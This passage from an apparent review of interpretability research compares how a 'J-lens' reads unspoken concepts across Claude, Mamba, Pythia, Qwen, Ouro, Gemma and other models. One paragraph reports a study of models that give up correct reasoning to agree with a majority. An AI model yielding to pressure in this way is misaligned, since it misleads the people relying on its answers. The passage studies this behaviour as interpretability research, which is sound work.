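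Pythia is the most informative comparison because it is an ordinary transformer about as large as the first two Mamba models. Swaps worked no better in Pythia than in those models, so the weak results for Mamba probably have more to do with size and ability than with the lack of attention heads. Ability isn't the whole explanation, though, because Nemotron answered more questions correctly than Ouro, yet swaps worked much less often in Nemotron.

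Model size also affects the lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares the J-lens with the logit lens on two of the smaller GPT-2 models. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where it won the remaining layer by a single rank. Several changes to the method, including more data, did not reverse the result. The J-lens also predicts Claude's next token worse than the logit lens does, so a ranking test supports or undermines the workspace account only if the test is for unspoken concepts. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the J-lens is better for every model. In Nemotron, it beat the logit lens on only one of six sets of prompts, although it did better overall in Pythia.

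As the models read long lists of words, an average of 2.4 words remained readable in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in Qwen, the largest of the three. A different way of counting roughly doubled or tripled each figure. Wang and Reid reasonably conclude that the figures measure how much the lens can extract, not how much the models remember, so Qwen's lower figure probably doesn't mean it has less capacity. They compare their figures with an original estimate of 25, but that estimate counted active J-lens vectors. For lists of unrelated words, Claude's readouts held about six words.

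### Before and after post-training

A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but has not yet been turned into an assistant by post-training. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of a workspace in Claude's base model too. Butlin and colleagues say in the external commentary that the base model's J-space represents properties of the user while the model reads the user's message, whereas after post-training it sometimes contains the assistant's possible reactions. Dehaene and Naccache call this one of the study's most arresting results, and interpret it to mean that the workspace exists first and acquires the assistant's point of view later.

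Results from open models support the first half of this account. The version of Gemma 3 4B in which *J-Space* found "spiders" was a base model, and the Mamba models had been trained only to predict text from the Pile, a large public text collection. A model can therefore have readable unspoken concepts without being trained to hold conversations or follow instructions.

Later training can change how selective the readable content is. Wang and Reid repeated their experiments on a version of Ouro that its developers had trained further on about 8.3 million examples of reasoning. Most results hardly changed. But the language of a passage, which had been somewhat more readable when the task required it, became equally readable either way. The switch between two blended countries also became sharper, with its 10-to-90-percent width falling from 0.55 to 0.20. Selectivity thus fell while abruptness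 rose, which would be surprising if both came from a single mechanism that controls entry to a workspace.

### Where the band lies and how sharply it begins

In Qwen3.6-27B, readable unspoken concepts were absent before about 32 percent of the model's depth and filled a band from 38 to 76 percent. The band starts at almost the same depth as in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Ouro, a similar band appears in the second half of each loop, while Huginn has no fixed band.

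Results also vary among ordinary transformers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Steering with J-lens vectors worked at middle depth in 18 of them and at a later depth in Qwen3-8B. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines models that give up a correct line of reasoning to agree with a majority. In two Qwen models, the J-lens detected the unspoken step many layers before the logit lens did. In a Gemma model, both lenses detected it only near the output. In a Llama model, the J-lens detected the step from about layer 17 when the other participants agreed, but when the model had given in, neither lens detected much before the last layers. The depth at which a concept becomes readable can depend on the situation as well as the model.

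A concept may also become readable too late for changing it to affect the answer. *MicroLens* (2026) studies an antonym task in Gemma 3 4B, where the word "undue" should lead to "due". Replacing "undue" with "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20 of 34. In earlier layers, the lens could not read the word. From layer 21, changing the word had no effect because later tokens had already drawn on its information. Another word, "comfortable", had no usable layers because the lens first ranked it near the top at layer 23. A researcher who tried a swap there might wrongly conclude that the task did not depend on the concept.

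The abruptness of the switch between two countries varies even more:

| Model | Width in the residual stream | Width in the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.10 | – |
| Mamba-2 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Mamba-1 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.41 | – |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.55 | – |
| Mamba-3 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A response that changed in exact proportion to the blend would have a width of 0.8. The recurrent states therefore show no sign of a sudden switch, and neither does Mamba-3's residual stream. Yet Mamba-3 reported about half of the concepts injected into its state, while Qwen reported none. A model can thus make content available for report without an abrupt transition, and an abrupt transition does not guarantee report. (Rahbar's layer-to-layer Ignition Index was also lower for Mamba models.)

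### Content outside the J-space that changes the output

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude rarely reported the part of an injected concept that lies outside the J-space. Pranav Viswanath describes a similar experiment in a forum post. He split the vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "democracy" into the two parts and injected them separately. The model reported the J-space part at once but denied noticing the remainder, which supports a difference in what the model can report. The remainder still influenced the model's behaviour, and a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, detected it.

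*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most direct counterexample. At the position where the researchers intervened, the J-lens listed words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". The model gave an accepting response in 46.7 percent of trials. Swapping the J-space component left this rate between 45 and 46.7 percent, whether the component consisted of 5 or 200 J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder reduced the rate to zero. An equally large change in a random direction reduced it only to 35 percent, so general damage does not explain the drop to zero.

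Deciding whether to accept or reject something based on evidence seems more like a flexible task than like wrapping lines, yet the representation that determined the decision was outside the J-space. Averaging may hide this representation because it favours different words in different contexts. When the researchers split the same activations with a sparse autoencoder, both parts had large effects, so how the influence is divided depends on the method of splitting. One task cannot overturn the results on countries and spiders, but it shows that being outside the J-space is not a reliable test for routine processing.

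### Transformers, language training or the lens

The Mamba results are evidence against the idea that readable, influential concepts occur only in transformers. They do not yet show that Mamba models separate routine from flexible uses of the same information. As in Qwen, the language of a passage was much more readable in the residual stream when a task required it explicitly, but this again measures only readability. Nobody has shown in a Mamba model that swapping the language changes answers about it while leaving the continuation intact.

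Language training is a better candidate for the common cause, since all these models learned to predict text and the base models show readable concepts before any post-training. However, because all of them had this training, comparing them cannot isolate its effect. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* finds that J-lens vectors have roughly the same arrangement in language and vision models, apart from a rotation. This suggests that the relations between concepts don't come from text alone, but it does not show that vision models use those concepts for many tasks.

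Some of the apparent structure clearly comes from the lens. In Huginn, the readable region moved whenever Wang and Reid aimed the lens at a different repetition. Concepts also seemed to accumulate as the model ran when there were lenses at only four points, but this trend disappeared once every repetition had its own lens. Ostrow and colleagues showed that the averaging also favours steady influences in any network. The exact edges of a band are therefore less trustworthy than the finding that a swap changes an answer predictably.

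Wang and Reid propose following models through pretraining to find out when the J-space emerges. Pythia would be convenient for this because its training snapshots are public. The most useful version would run the language swap at every stage, on a larger model that can do the tasks. If the swap affected continuation and explicit questions equally at first and differently only later, the model would have learned the split during training, since the method of building the lens would not have changed.
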